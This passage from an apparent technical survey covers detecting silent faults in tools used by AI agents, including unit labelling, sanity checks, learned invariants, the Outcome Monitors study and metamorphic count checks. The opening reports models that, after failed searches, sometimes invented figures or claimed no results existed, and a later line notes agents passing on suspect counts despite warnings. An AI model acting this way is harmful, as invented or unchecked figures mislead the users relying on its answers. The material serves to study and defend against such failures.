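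They also let the models continue to a final answer. In 94 runs, the last search returned no results, although the true answers were in the millions. The models tried another value in 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. In one run, the model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", when the accepted term was "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the final answer was that no such people existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12% it contained an invented figure.

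Listing all the allowed values in the schema also fixed an error that SilentProbe couldn't detect. A car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", though it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and got a believable list of the wrong cars. The request was valid and the filter worked, so comparing results with and without the filter didn't reveal the error.

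The remedy requires a complete list of values, which is impossible for free text such as a company's name. Li and colleagues tested 19 free-text parameters and found nine that seemed to have no effect, but they could confirm this for only two, because the other searches returned too few results. A list of values doesn't catch a misspelled parameter name either. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services, four ignored it and returned normal results.

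A list of allowed values also doesn't protect against a change in what those values mean. The carrier could keep "returned" among the allowed statuses but start applying it only to parcels that had arrived back at the warehouse. Every request would still be valid, and the shop's October total in the contract would still be 1,240. To catch the change, the shop would need another known-answer call, for a parcel it knew was on its way back.

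## Attaching units and definitions to the values a tool returns

A known-answer call tests a tool only at the moment of the call. If every value came labeled with its unit and what it measures, a program could check those labels against what the agent needs on every call. Computer scientists solved part of this problem in the 1990s by making compilers check the units in ordinary programs.

### Dimensions as lists of exponents

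A dimension is the kind of quantity a number measures, such as length or mass. *Programming languages and dimensions* (Kennedy, 1996) describes it as a class of units that can be converted into one another. Metres and feet, for example, share the dimension of length.

Scientists build most dimensions from a few base ones. If the base dimensions are mass, length and time, in that order, three exponents describe any mechanical quantity:

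| Quantity | Dimension | Exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | mass | (1, 0, 0) |
| Acceleration | length ÷ time² | (0, 1, −2) |
| Force | mass × length ÷ time² | (1, 1, −2) |

Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing them subtracts the exponents. Dividing a force by a mass gives (1, 1, −2) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, −2), which is an acceleration. Adding, subtracting or comparing two quantities makes sense only if their exponents are identical, so adding a force to a mass is meaningless.

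Many compilers include a type checker, which rejects certain mistakes before a program runs, such as adding a number to a piece of text. Kennedy extended type checking to dimensions. The programmer labels some of the numbers, and an algorithm works out the dimensions of everything calculated from them. It can also work out general rules for functions, such as that squaring a quantity of any dimension d produces one of dimension d².

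Two quantities can have matching exponents and still not be comparable. Torque and energy both have the exponents (1, 2, −2) for mass, length and time, but it usually makes no sense to add them. In robotics, two positions can both be in metres but measured from different reference points, a problem that *PHYSFRAME* (2021) addresses with a type checker for frames of reference. Similarly, gross and net weight are both masses, so their exponents don't distinguish them.

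### Units of measure in F#

Microsoft built Kennedy's idea into its programming language F# in 2008. The F# checker tracks named units, so it can tell kilograms from pounds as well as masses from forces:

```
[<Measure>] type kg
[<Measure>] type lb
[<Measure>] type m
[<Measure>] type s
[<Measure>] type N = kg m / s^2

let mass  = 2.40<kg>
let force = 23.5<N>

let a = force / mass              // accepted: 9.79 m/s^2
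let b = force + mass              // rejected: N is not kg

let toKg (w : float<lb>) = w * 0.4536<kg/lb>
let c = mass + 5.29<lb>           // rejected: lb is not kg
let d = mass + toKg 5.29<lb>      // accepted: 4.80 kg
```

A check of dimensions alone would accept the sum `c`. It would also have accepted the mix of newton-seconds and pound-force seconds that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, because both units have the dimensional exponents (1, 1, −1).

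F# doesn't convert pounds to kilograms automatically. The programmer has to supply the conversion factor, in kilograms per pound. If they divide by the factor instead of multiplying, the result is in lb²/kg and the checker rejects it. The same check would have exposed the error in the fuel calculation on Air Canada Flight 143 if the factor of 1.77 had carried its unit, pounds per litre. The checker doesn't verify the factor's value, so typing 0.5436 instead of 0.4536 would produce a wrong weight that still passes the check.

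For programs in other languages, *SA4U* (2022) presents another approach, static analysis, which searches a program's code for unit errors without running it.

### Where the protection ends

According to F#'s *Units of Measure*, a chapter of the language's specification, the compiler erases all units once it has checked them. The running program handles plain numbers, and it receives plain numbers from outside. Before the checker can help with a value from the parcel tool, a programmer has to attach a unit by hand:

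```
let received = 5.29                  // a bare number from the tool
let weight   = received * 1.0<kg>    // the programmer's assumption
```

The checker then makes sure that the rest of the program treats `weight` as kilograms. It doesn't test the assumption in the second line, so after the tool switches to pounds, the program still compiles and runs but gives the wrong surcharge.

*Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997) proved that a program that passes such a checker behaves the same whichever units it uses. If the shop changed both the parcel weights and the 5 kg surcharge limit to pounds, it would surcharge the same parcels. The silent change does harm because it converts the weights but leaves the limit at 5.

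Kennedy's thesis describes a unit lost between a person and a machine. In June 1985, the crew of the space shuttle Discovery had to turn a mirror towards a laser on Mauna Kea in Hawaii. They entered the height of the site, 10,023 feet, into a guidance system that expected nautical miles. The shuttle turned upside down and pointed the mirror at a spot 10,023 nautical miles up. Kennedy notes that the fault lay in the interface between the crew and the computer. Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, Kennedy's introduction to the feature, suggests that unit checking would very probably have prevented the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. That seems too confident, because each team's program could have passed its own check if the file between them didn't carry the unit.

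### Formats that carry the unit and the definition

Programs that exchange units need to use the same code for each unit. The Unified Code for Units of Measure, or UCUM, is a widely used set of such codes. It was meant to improve on older standards. In one of them, "cd" could mean either a candela, a unit of brightness, or a hundredth of a day. Another could not distinguish the three systems of mass used in the United States for general trade, pharmacy and precious metals.

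UCUM defines each unit by a list of exponents and a numeric factor. A program can therefore check that two units have the same exponents and then convert between them:

```
new value  =  old value × (factor of old unit ÷ factor of new unit)
           =  5.29 × (453.6 g ÷ 1000 g)
           =  2.40 kg
```

Temperatures are an exception because the unit alone doesn't show which conversion to use. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points, so a temperature of 10°C is 50°F, but a rise of 10°C is a rise of 18°F.

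Hospitals exchange measurements through FHIR, a standard from the health-data organization HL7. Its Quantity type has five fields, which the documentation of HAPI FHIR, a software library for the standard, describes:

- `value`, the number
- `comparator`, a sign such as "<" for a result known only to be below the stated value
- `unit`, the unit in a form that people can read
- `code`, the unit in a form that programs can process
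- `system`, the coding system that the code comes from, such as UCUM

A Quantity doesn't record what was measured. HL7 notes that the kind of quantity often depends on the context, so a program that copies the Quantity out of a patient's record can lose the definition of the value.

Climate researchers also attach definitions to their data. *NetCDF Climate and Forecast (CF) Metadata Conventions* is designed to make files "self-describing", so that people and programs can interpret them with as little outside information as possible. Version 1.13, from December 2025, requires a unit for nearly every variable that represents a dimensional quantity. It also provides a table of standard names with written definitions, so a file can distinguish `air_temperature` from `surface_temperature` even though both may be in kelvins. For temperatures, it strongly recommends another label that marks the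 value as a point on a scale, a difference or "unknown".

Standard names are optional, however, and a program that follows the conventions treats a variable without a unit as a pure number. A variable whose unit was forgotten can therefore look like one that was meant to have none.

### A self-describing parcel response

These standards suggest what a tool should return with a number: its unit, its definition, its source, the time of the observation and the version of the method that produced it. The parcel tool's response would then look like this:

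```
{"status": "delivered",
 "weight": {"value": 2.40,
            "unit": "kg",
            "definition": "gross_weight",
            "source": "carrier_scales",
            "observed_at": "2026-10-14T09:32Z",
            "method_version": "3.1"}}
```

The documentation would define `gross_weight` as the weight including packaging. A fixed term is more useful here than a sentence because the harness can compare it with the term it expects. The time shows whether the weight is recent, and the version can reveal changes that the other fields miss, such as a new rounding rule.

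The meaning of a count depends on which filters the tool applied, so the tool should return those filters with the count, including any the caller didn't set, for example `"statuses": "all"`. Returning them would also reveal some of the ignored filters that Li and colleagues found with SilentProbe.

If the carrier keeps its labels accurate, each of the four changes now alters at least one of them:

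| Change | New value | New label | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5.29 | `"unit": "lb"` | Convert to 2.40 kg |
| Defaults | 1,178 | `"statuses": "all_except_returned"` | Repeat the request and ask for every status |
| Meaning | 2.15 | `"definition": "net_weight"` | Stop, because it can't recover the gross weight |
| Data source | 2.50 | `"source": "seller_declaration"` | Stop, or use the weight with a warning |

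A unit label alone would reveal only the first change. Net weight is also in kilograms, so the third response would pass any check of units or dimensions.

The labels help only if they change along with the data. Suppose a programmer hard-coded "kg" into the response, and the carrier's database later switched to pounds. The tool would return 5.29 labeled "kg". That is worse than a bare 5.29, because a reader might ask what unit a bare number is in but would have no obvious reason to question "kg". The American diagnosis categories had a similar fault when their names stayed the same after their definitions changed.

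A safer design stores the unit with the number when the scales record the weight, and the tool copies both from that record. The known-answer call for parcel T-1 is still useful for testing the labels, because a result of "22.05 kg" for a 10 kg parcel would show that the label is wrong.

Labels can also disappear before they reach the agent. In Singh and colleagues' audit of scientific tools, missing data or fields were the most common type of problem, occurring 38 times across 91 confirmed failures. For example, one database's website displays estimated probabilities that a peptide kills microbes or damages blood cells, but its API omits them. Problems with attributing data to a source occurred 18 times.

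### How language models handle units

An agent that receives "5.29 lb" still has to use the unit correctly. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open-weight models two versions of 1,000 problems. The second version stated the quantities in a smaller unit, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m, but still asked for the answer in the original unit. The three Qwen3.5 models did no worse on the second version, and GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 97.1%. Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten, as if it had calculated in centimetres and labelled the result as metres.

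Two of the six problem templates accounted for most of Mistral's errors, and the systems ran with reasoning switched off or set low. The results may therefore be weak evidence about the best current models. The conversions also involved only exact, registered sub-units like centimetres, which are easier to convert than pounds and kilograms.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied a simpler task, deciding which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models were less accurate when the quantities were close. A rough rule based on the difference between the numbers and the difference in scale between the units fitted their choices better than exact conversion did. The researchers could also steer the answers by altering the models' internal representations of these two differences. Checking a parcel against a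 surcharge limit requires the same kind of comparison. A parcel of 10.9 lb weighs 4.94 kg, slightly below the 5 kg limit, although 10.9 is more than twice 5.

More capable models can notice a change of unit. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a partial solution that gave an intermediate result as 10,800 seconds, although the problem used minutes. The model noticed the inconsistency, recalculated the value as 180 minutes and answered correctly. Across models, though, models often carried a changed unit through the rest of a solution without comment, and they checked their work more often after arithmetic errors. Some of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so ambiguity may explain part of the measured effect.

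Converting units takes one line of ordinary code, so there is little reason to leave it to the model. The climate agent in *GCA Framework* (2026) receives units, times and locations with its tool results, and its control loop checks the units after each call. A tool can also reject a unit it doesn't recognize. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (2026), an agent recorded a temperature of 120 with the unit "C", which is also the symbol for the coulomb, a unit of electric charge. The tool rejected the entry and listed the units it accepted, and the agent tried again with "degree Celsius".

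### Cost, clutter and poor adoption

Labels lengthen the parcel response from 39 characters to 183, not counting line breaks. For an agent that reads a thousand parcels at once, the extra text would add to the cost, and the agent might overlook the weights among the labels. The CF conventions reduce the repetition by attaching one set of labels to a whole variable, which works if all its values have the same unit and source. Alternatively, the harness can check the full response and pass only "2.40 kg" to the model.

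Data producers also have to choose and maintain the labels. According to NASA, the list of CF attributes is so long that they are "constantly struggling" to decide which ones to attach. Software support for UCUM is also incomplete. HL7 reports that many servers can't interpret its full syntax for combining units and rely instead on a list of ready-made codes.

Hospital laboratory records can have missing or unexpected units, even though medicine has had standard codes for years. *Electronic health record data quality variability across a multistate clinical research network* reports that a check of laboratory values and their units found discrepancies for more than 10% of patients at every site and 99.4% at one. Some laboratories used units other than the ones listed in LOINC, a standard catalogue of medical tests, and some sites left the unit empty. An unlisted unit isn't necessarily wrong,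 so these figures don't measure how many results were false, but a program that assumed the listed unit would misread a value recorded in a different one. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* cites earlier work in which missing or inconsistent units affected up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

*Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, a paper on an international study of kidney disease, reports up to six different units for creatinine in a single data source. Creatinine is a waste product that doctors measure to assess the kidneys. Some records gave the result in millimoles, a unit of amount, not concentration, so a check of dimensions would have flagged them. Where many records had no known unit, the researchers inferred it from the distribution of the values when they could. That is fairly safe for creatinine,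 because 1 milligram per decilitre is about 88 micromoles per litre and the two sets of numbers barely overlap. It would be less safe for the weights of a shop's parcels, because pounds and kilograms differ only by a factor of 2.2 and the parcels vary by much more than that.

The shop can't force the carrier to label its weights. If the shop's harness adds "kg" to each bare number, that label records only the shop's assumption, so the harness should mark the unit as assumed and store the date T-1 last returned 10.0.

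## Checking each result as it arrives

When a tool returns bare numbers, the harness can still test whether each one is believable. Most of the checks below need only a request and its response, and the last also needs a stored copy of an earlier answer. They add almost no overhead, so the harness can run them on every call.

### Six checks for the parcel tool

Suppose the carrier's response also repeats the parcel's number and gives its dates, the price per kilogram and the charge:

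```
{"id": "P-1042", "status": "delivered",
 "sent": "2026-10-14", "delivered": "2026-10-16",
 "weight": 2.40, "rate": 1.50, "charge": 3.60}
```

The table runs from the cheapest check to the most informative.

| Check | Rule | A fault it catches | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and type | `weight` is a number | The text "2.40 kg" | Pounds, because 5.29 is also a number |
| Limits | `weight` is above 0 and at most 30, the carrier's maximum | Grams: 2,400 | Pounds, for any parcel under 13.6 kg |
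| Echoed arguments | `id` matches the request | Another parcel's record | Any change to the weight |
| Order of dates | `sent` is not after `delivered` | Two swapped dates | `delivered` starts to mean arrival at the local depot |
| Relations between fields | `charge` = `rate` × `weight` | Pounds, if the charge still depends on kilograms: 5.29 × 1.50 = 7.94, not 3.60 | Sellers' declared weights, if the carrier also charges by them: 2.50 × 1.50 = 3.75 |
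| Last value for the same item | `weight` is within 1% of the previous answer | Pounds, net weights or declared weights, for a parcel the shop has looked up before | A change that affects only new parcels |

The limit on weight can reveal a switch from kilograms to pounds, though rarely from a single result. Under the distribution of weights assumed earlier, about 2.4% of the parcels the carrier accepts weigh more than 13.6 kg, and their weights would exceed the limit of 30 if returned in pounds. Among 100 parcels, there is a 91% chance that at least one would exceed it.

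A tighter limit would catch a change sooner but would also flag genuinely heavy parcels. Hospitals face the same choice when they calculate children's doses by weight. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* points out that when software reads a weight in pounds as kilograms, the dose more than doubles. Alerts for very low and very high weights can catch this, but some children really are that light or heavy, and staff who see too many alerts begin to ignore them.

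Comparing fields can expose errors that no limit on a single field would catch. A height of 80 cm is normal for a toddler and a weight of 170 kg is possible for an adult, but one person can't have both. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* used the two fields to calculate body mass index and found 196 probable errors, in 0.13% of visit records. In some, height and weight appeared to have been swapped. The study also compared records over time and found that in 6.33% of visits, the record listed the patient as having no history of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, although an earlier record contained the diagnosis.

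Medical laboratories call a comparison with the previous value a delta check. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* traces it to a 1974 proposal for finding specimens that belonged to the wrong patient. According to *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, the check suits quantities that vary much less within one person than between people. Parcel weights fit this description well. A weight of 5.29 is unremarkable for a parcel, but P-1042 weighed 2.40 yesterday and shouldn't have changed.

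It is hard to choose how much change to allow between a patient's results. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, calculated the percentage differences between consecutive results from the same patient and used the 5th and 95th percentiles as limits. These limits flag about one ordinary pair in ten. For a sealed parcel, 1% is enough to allow for rounding. The shop can also repeat its count for a month that has ended, and a fall from 1,240 to 1,178 would show that the default had changed. This check wouldn't work for the current month, because its count rises every day.

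### Learning the rules from past results

Writing such rules by hand for hundreds of tools would take a long time. Software can instead learn them from past results, a method that comes from Daikon, a tool for analysing programs that Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) presented in *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*. For the parcel tool, it would work like this:

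1. The software lists candidate properties, such as `weight > 0`, `weight > 2`, `charge = 1.50 × weight` and `status = "delivered"`.
2. It tests each candidate against a set of good results and discards any that a result contradicts. The first returned parcel eliminates `status = "delivered"`.
3. It keeps a surviving candidate only if there were enough examples to make a coincidence unlikely.

The third step matters because half of the shop's parcels weigh more than 2 kg. The false rule `weight > 2` therefore has a 1/8 chance of fitting three results, but only about a 1/1,000 chance of fitting ten. Daikon estimates the probability that each property would appear by chance, and reports a property only if that probability is below a chosen threshold. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) says that the tool checks 75 types of property.

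More examples don't help if they are all alike. In one demonstration, Daikon reported that a list never contained an empty element, but this was true only because the test program had never added one. *AGORA* (2023) adapted Daikon to web APIs, and *SATORI* (2025) warns that a version of that method can learn incomplete or invalid rules if the examples lack variety or include faulty responses. If the carrier had switched to pounds before the shop began collecting examples, the learned rules would describe weights in pounds.

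Dip and colleagues use a simple formula for how far to trust a learned rule. If it has held in all n good examples, they estimate the chance that it wrongly flags the next good result as

```
estimated false-alarm rate  =  1 / (n + 2)
```

This is the rule of succession, which assumes that every possible false-alarm rate was equally likely before the first example. Two examples give 25%, and it takes 98 to reach 1%.

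A person can also review the rules. Raz (2004), in *Helping Everyday Users Find Anomalies in Data Feeds*, built a system that learns candidate rules from a data stream and asks the user to sort them into three groups: rules that should always hold, rules that should hold but whose numbers will change, and rules to reject. An expert tried it on data from a Minnesota road scale that weighed moving trucks. Its operators had set upper limits but no lower ones, because they worried only about overestimates. The learned lower limits immediately flagged many vehicles with a single axle, which suggested a fault in the system. The expert had analysed the same data before, but this time found problems within hours that had taken the operators months to find.

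### Outcome Monitors

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, applied learned rules to agents. Their software collects the results of fault-free runs and accepts a rule only if every example satisfies it:

| Learned rule | Evidence required | What it could learn about parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and types | Fields present in every result, with the types seen there | `weight` is always present and is a number |
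| Echo | At least 2 calls | `id` repeats the number in the request |
| Positive value | At least 3 results | `weight` is above 0 |
| Known categories | At least 4 results, with no more than 8 different values | `status` is "in transit", "delivered" or "returned" |
| Linear relation | At least 4 results, with at least 3 different values | `charge` is 1.50 × `weight` |
| Order of dates | At least 2 results | `sent` is not after `delivered` |

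The rules for categories and dates apply only to fields with certain names. No rule sets an upper limit or compares a value with the previous one for the same item. The software learned 15,041 rules in under two seconds, without calling a language model, from 400 fault-free tasks in ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues.

Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested these rules on tasks that had not been used to learn them. The rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier detector that used only schemas had flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct results. The false-alarm rate is much lower than one would expect from the rule of succession with so few examples, probably because a property such as an echoed number is usually either part of a tool's design or soon contradicted.

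Both rates are per result, so false alarms accumulate over a task. With ten calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9861¹⁰ ≈ 13%. In a separate test without faults, 14 of 114 runs had a false alarm.

When a result breaks a rule, the software passes it to the agent unchanged but attaches a note. For a negative parcel weight, the agent would see something like this:

```
{"tool_result": {"status": "delivered", "weight": -2.40},
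 "outcome_contract": {
   "status": "inconsistent",
   "violation": {"tool": "get_parcel",
                 "property": "nonpositive_value",
                 "path": "weight",
                 "expected": "above 0",
                 "observed": -2.40},
   "admissible_recovery_tools": ["get_parcel", "get_label"]}}
```

The note doesn't restrict what the agent can do next. Its last line names the original tool and any substitutes available to the agent, which the software takes from the benchmark's public list of alternatives.

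In the main experiment, two DeepSeek and two Qwen models each attempted 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, each with a silent fault. They completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without notes and 90 (28.1%) with them, so 230 runs with notes still failed. The notes turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested MiniMax M3 separately, and it completed 5 of 80 tasks without notes and 20 with them. All the agents had already been prompted to consider whether values were reasonable, so the notes helped beyond that general instruction.

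To find out which part of the note helped, Panthi and Abdelfattah added a general warning to every result in another 57 tasks, with and without the list of tools. Two DeepSeek models completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with the warning alone and 43 with the warning and the list. A note that identified the broken rule did no better than a general warning when both included the list (40 and 43 of 114), though a test of this size could miss a difference of up to about 18 percentage points.

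The agents apparently needed to know where else to get the value more than what was wrong with it. The results for a schema-only detector fit this explanation less well, because its notes seldom listed a substitute but still raised completion from 13 to 21 of 80, a gain that could be due to chance. If listing substitutes is what matters, the notes would help less in a shop whose only source of parcel weights is the carrier's tool.

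The benefit also depended on whether the fault prevented the agent from finishing. In a simulated online shop, Panthi and Abdelfattah planted either an order status that didn't exist or a payment that no longer matched the price of the items. With notes, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 50 tasks instead of 6 when the status was wrong, but it completed 35 of 50 with or without notes when the payment was wrong.

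Panthi and Abdelfattah designed those shop faults so that their rules could detect them. For a harder test, they used eight types of fault based on the incidents in Wu's personal assistant, and these faults were written without knowledge of the rules. Detection fell to about 46%. The rules caught 83% of faults in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 22% of those inside plausible text, and missed every text cut short.

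They also ran the method on recorded responses from 427 public tools, where it flagged 0.80% of the responses. Some flagged responses were real failures, such as an error message inside a response marked as successful, but nobody checked them all. On these tools, the method mostly checked the form of the responses. Unexpected fields accounted for 61.7% of the broken rules, while non-positive values and broken linear relations together made up only 1.3%.

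### How many alarms are true

The value of an alarm also depends on how common faults are. If a share p of results is faulty, Panthi and Abdelfattah's two rates give

```
share of alarms that are true  =  0.796 × p / (0.796 × p + 0.0139 × (1 − p))
```

For 100,000 results, this means:

| | 1 result in 1,000 is faulty | 1 result in 20 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results | 100 | 5,000 |
| True alarms | 80 | 3,980 |
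| False alarms | 1,389 | 1,321 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 5% | 75% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. In the first, correct results outnumber faulty ones so heavily that even a 1.39% false-alarm rate produces 17 false alarms for every true one. With the 46% detection rate from the harder test, the share of alarms that are true falls to 3% in the first column and 64% in the second.

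An alarm that is true 5% of the time is enough reason to repeat the known-answer call for parcel T-1, which takes one request, but not to stop sending parcels. Repeating the call that raised the alarm is less useful, because Dip and colleagues found that false alarms from learned rules tend to recur when the same correct result breaks the same mistaken rule again.

Faults from a silent change also start all at once. When the parcel tool switches to pounds, every weight it returns from then on is wrong. Alarms on many different parcels within an hour are therefore stronger evidence than the table suggests, unless they all come from one badly learned rule.

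### Wrong values that pass every check

Dip and colleagues also tried the Outcome Monitors rules on a catalogue service that returned only the number of matching records. When the service ignored a filter, it returned the wrong count, but still as a positive whole number in the right field. As described in the first section, these learned rules flagged faulty runs less often than fault-free ones. Agents gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of the faulty runs with no protection and in 70.9% when the harness blocked every flagged result.

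Asking the model to make the same kinds of check worked no better. Dip and colleagues gave agents a checklist covering whether the fields were present, the result matched the request, the values were plausible, and the result was consistent with itself. Agents still answered wrongly in 72.3% of the faulty runs. The faulty results passed every check on the list, so a careful reader would have had the same trouble.

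The parcel tool's original response contains only a status and a weight, so there is equally little to check. If the shop has never looked up P-1042 before, a weight of 5.29 passes all six checks, as do the net weight of 2.15 and the declared weight of 2.50. A first count of 1,178 for October passes too.

Extra fields help only if the change leaves them inconsistent. If the carrier converts both the weight to pounds and its rate to a price per pound, the rate becomes 0.68 and the charge is still 5.29 × 0.68 = 3.60. Any correct formula that links the fields will still hold, for the same reason as in Kennedy's proof about programs. The shop's own limit of 30 can reveal the switch for heavy parcels only because the carrier didn't convert it.

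## Testing relations between results when the right answer is unknown

The shop knows what test parcel T-1 weighs and how many parcels it sent in October, but not how many of last week's parcels reached Germany, so the agent asks the tool. When the right answer is unknown, the harness can still send a second, related request and check that the two answers are consistent.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct, such as the known weight of T-1. Many outputs have no practical oracle, which testers call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs* (Segura, Parejo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a search for albums called "redhouse" on the music service Spotify, which returned 21 albums. A tester would have to know the whole catalogue to say whether 21 was right.

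Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking relations between a program's results when the right answer is unknown. One example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. Checking that no shorter route exists is hard, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the total. Their faulty program returned a distance of 34 for one pair of points, and these two kinds of check exposed the error without anyone working out the true distance.

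A rule like this is a metamorphic relation, an invariant that links the results of two or more related requests. Chen, Cheung and Yiu built new tests from the results of passing tests, which testers usually set aside. They also meant the method for programs already in use, but said the extra requests there shouldn't modify live data. A harness can therefore safely repeat a request for a count, but not one that makes a booking.

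### Property-based testing

A tester can try a relation on a few hand-picked requests or let software generate hundreds. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presents a tool that generates test inputs for Haskell programs. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs. For example, reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. When Claessen and Hughes misstated the property by leaving the order unchanged, QuickCheck found a counterexample on its first test, the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

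For the parcel tool, the method could work like this:

1. The tester states a property: adding a filter must never raise a count.
2. The software generates a random request, such as parcels sent in October, already delivered, under 7.3 kg and addressed to Germany.
3. It compares the counts with and without the last filter.
4. If the filter raises the count, the software removes the other filters one at a time, and leaves each one out if the failure persists without it.

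The last step is called shrinking. If the failure persists with only the country filter left, the tester knows to examine that filter. The need for shrinking became clear early on. *SmartCheck* quotes a QuickCheck user who sometimes got counterexamples too large to understand. According to *Some stuff on example simplification in Hypothesis* (2015), a post by the developer of a similar tool, a failing list reported as [1, 2, 3] probably began with about 20 elements, including numbers like 349781419708474.

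Random inputs can also make a test look more thorough than it is. A function that Claessen and Hughes tested, which inserts a number into a sorted list, passed all 100 tests, but only 19 of them used a list with more than one element. Random parcel filters have the same weakness because many combinations match nothing, and a count that stays at 0 satisfies the property whether or not the filters work. Segura and colleagues found that random dictionary words rarely matched any albums, so they built a list of 1,897 words from popular artists' album titles.

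### Relations that failed on Spotify and YouTube

Segura and colleagues sorted the relations they expected of web APIs into six patterns. Each pattern turned up at least one fault:

| Pattern | What must hold | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Changing the page size doesn't change the results | Spotify found 21 albums for "redhouse", then 27 with larger pages |
| Equivalence | Sorting doesn't change which items appear | YouTube found 15 videos for "winter pentathlon 1949", then none when sorted by date |
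| Subset | A filter can only remove items | Spotify found 35 albums for "banana boat", then 45 when limited to those playable in Spain |
| Disjoint | Results for separate categories don't overlap | A YouTube search for videos from before 1 May 2015 included one from 25 May |
| Complete | The parts add up to the whole | Spotify found 27 albums for "mended", but 1 that also matched "with" and 25 that didn't |
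| Difference | Two requests with different settings produce results that differ in those settings | YouTube ignored a setting that should stop other sites from embedding a video |

Segura and colleagues tested only three operations on each service. They identified 20 relations for Spotify and 40 for YouTube, and ran 4,720 tests. The results violated 21 of the relations and revealed 11 separate issues. The companies' developers or other users confirmed 10 of these issues.

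The "redhouse" fault was a silent change. Spotify's developers explained that it was an unwanted side effect of an earlier fix, and they repaired it two weeks after the report. In the meantime, every search succeeded and returned a believable list of albums.

A violation can also come from a long-standing defect. The YouTube relations about sorting failed in 99.5% of tests. YouTube had listed the problem as a defect since 2013 and in 2016 marked it as one it would not fix. A relation that nearly always fails can't be used to detect a later change, so the shop should first confirm that a relation holds for its tool.

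### The count identity

The relation that failed for "mended" is especially useful for counts. Every parcel either went to Germany or didn't. Let N be the count that the tool returns, C a condition such as "to Germany", and F all the other conditions in the request. Then

```
N(F and C)  +  N(F and not C)  =  N(F)
```

Dip and colleagues call this the count identity and have the harness test it during live calls, by sending the two extra requests itself. (It makes sense to leave this to the harness, since agents that received only a warning often reported the suspect count anyway.)

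Suppose the shop sent 300 parcels last week and the carrier has delivered 250 of them, 60 to Germany and 190 elsewhere. Of the 50 still on their way, 12 are going to Germany. The table shows what a working tool and three faulty ones would return:

| Request | Working tool | Country filter ignored | Counts capped at 50 | "And" treated as "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, to Germany | 60 | 250 | 50 | 262 |
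| Delivered, elsewhere | 190 | 250 | 50 | 288 |
| Sum of these two | 250 | 500 | 100 | 550 |
| Delivered, any country | 250 | 250 | 50 | 250 |

An answer of 250 parcels to Germany would look reasonable on its own, but the sum of 500 can't be right, because only 250 parcels were delivered in total.

The harness has to repeat the test for every condition. If the tool ignored the status filter, it would return 72 parcels for Germany, 228 for elsewhere and 300 for any country, and the first two counts would still add up to the third. Splitting the parcels to Germany by status exposes the fault, because the tool returns 72 for "delivered", 72 for "not delivered" and 72 for all parcels to Germany, which don't add up.

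Dip and colleagues compared the two versions of the test on a simulated catalogue with six kinds of planted fault. Testing only the last condition flagged 88.0% of the faulty results, and testing every condition flagged 97.2%. In the remaining cases, the ignored filter happened not to change the count. Neither version flagged any results from the fault-free service.

An alarm means that something is wrong with the tool, but the count the agent wanted may still be right. A tool that ignores the word "not" would correctly return 60 for Germany and also return 60 for "not Germany", and the sum of 120 would set off the alarm. Dip and colleagues tested six further faults, written after they had finalized the method, and their results suggest that such alarms could be common. By their figures, the check flagged 122 of 216 results, and the original count was right in 43 of those. It also missed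 53 of the 132 wrong counts.

Some tools can't filter for "not Germany". The harness can instead add up the counts for every possible value, which is practical for three parcel statuses but slow for 200 countries.

### Missing values and query partitioning

The identity also assumes that every parcel has a country. Suppose the carrier left the country blank for 5 of the 190 parcels that went elsewhere. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing a blank with "Germany" gives neither true nor false but "unknown". A filter treats unknown as false, as Snowflake's *Ternary logic* explains, and the opposite of unknown is still unknown. The 5 parcels therefore drop out of both requests, and the sum is 60 + 185 = 245 although the tool works as designed. A third request, for parcels with no country, restores the balance:

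```
N(F and C)  +  N(F and not C)  +  N(F and C is unknown)  =  N(F)
    60      +       185        +            5            =  250
```

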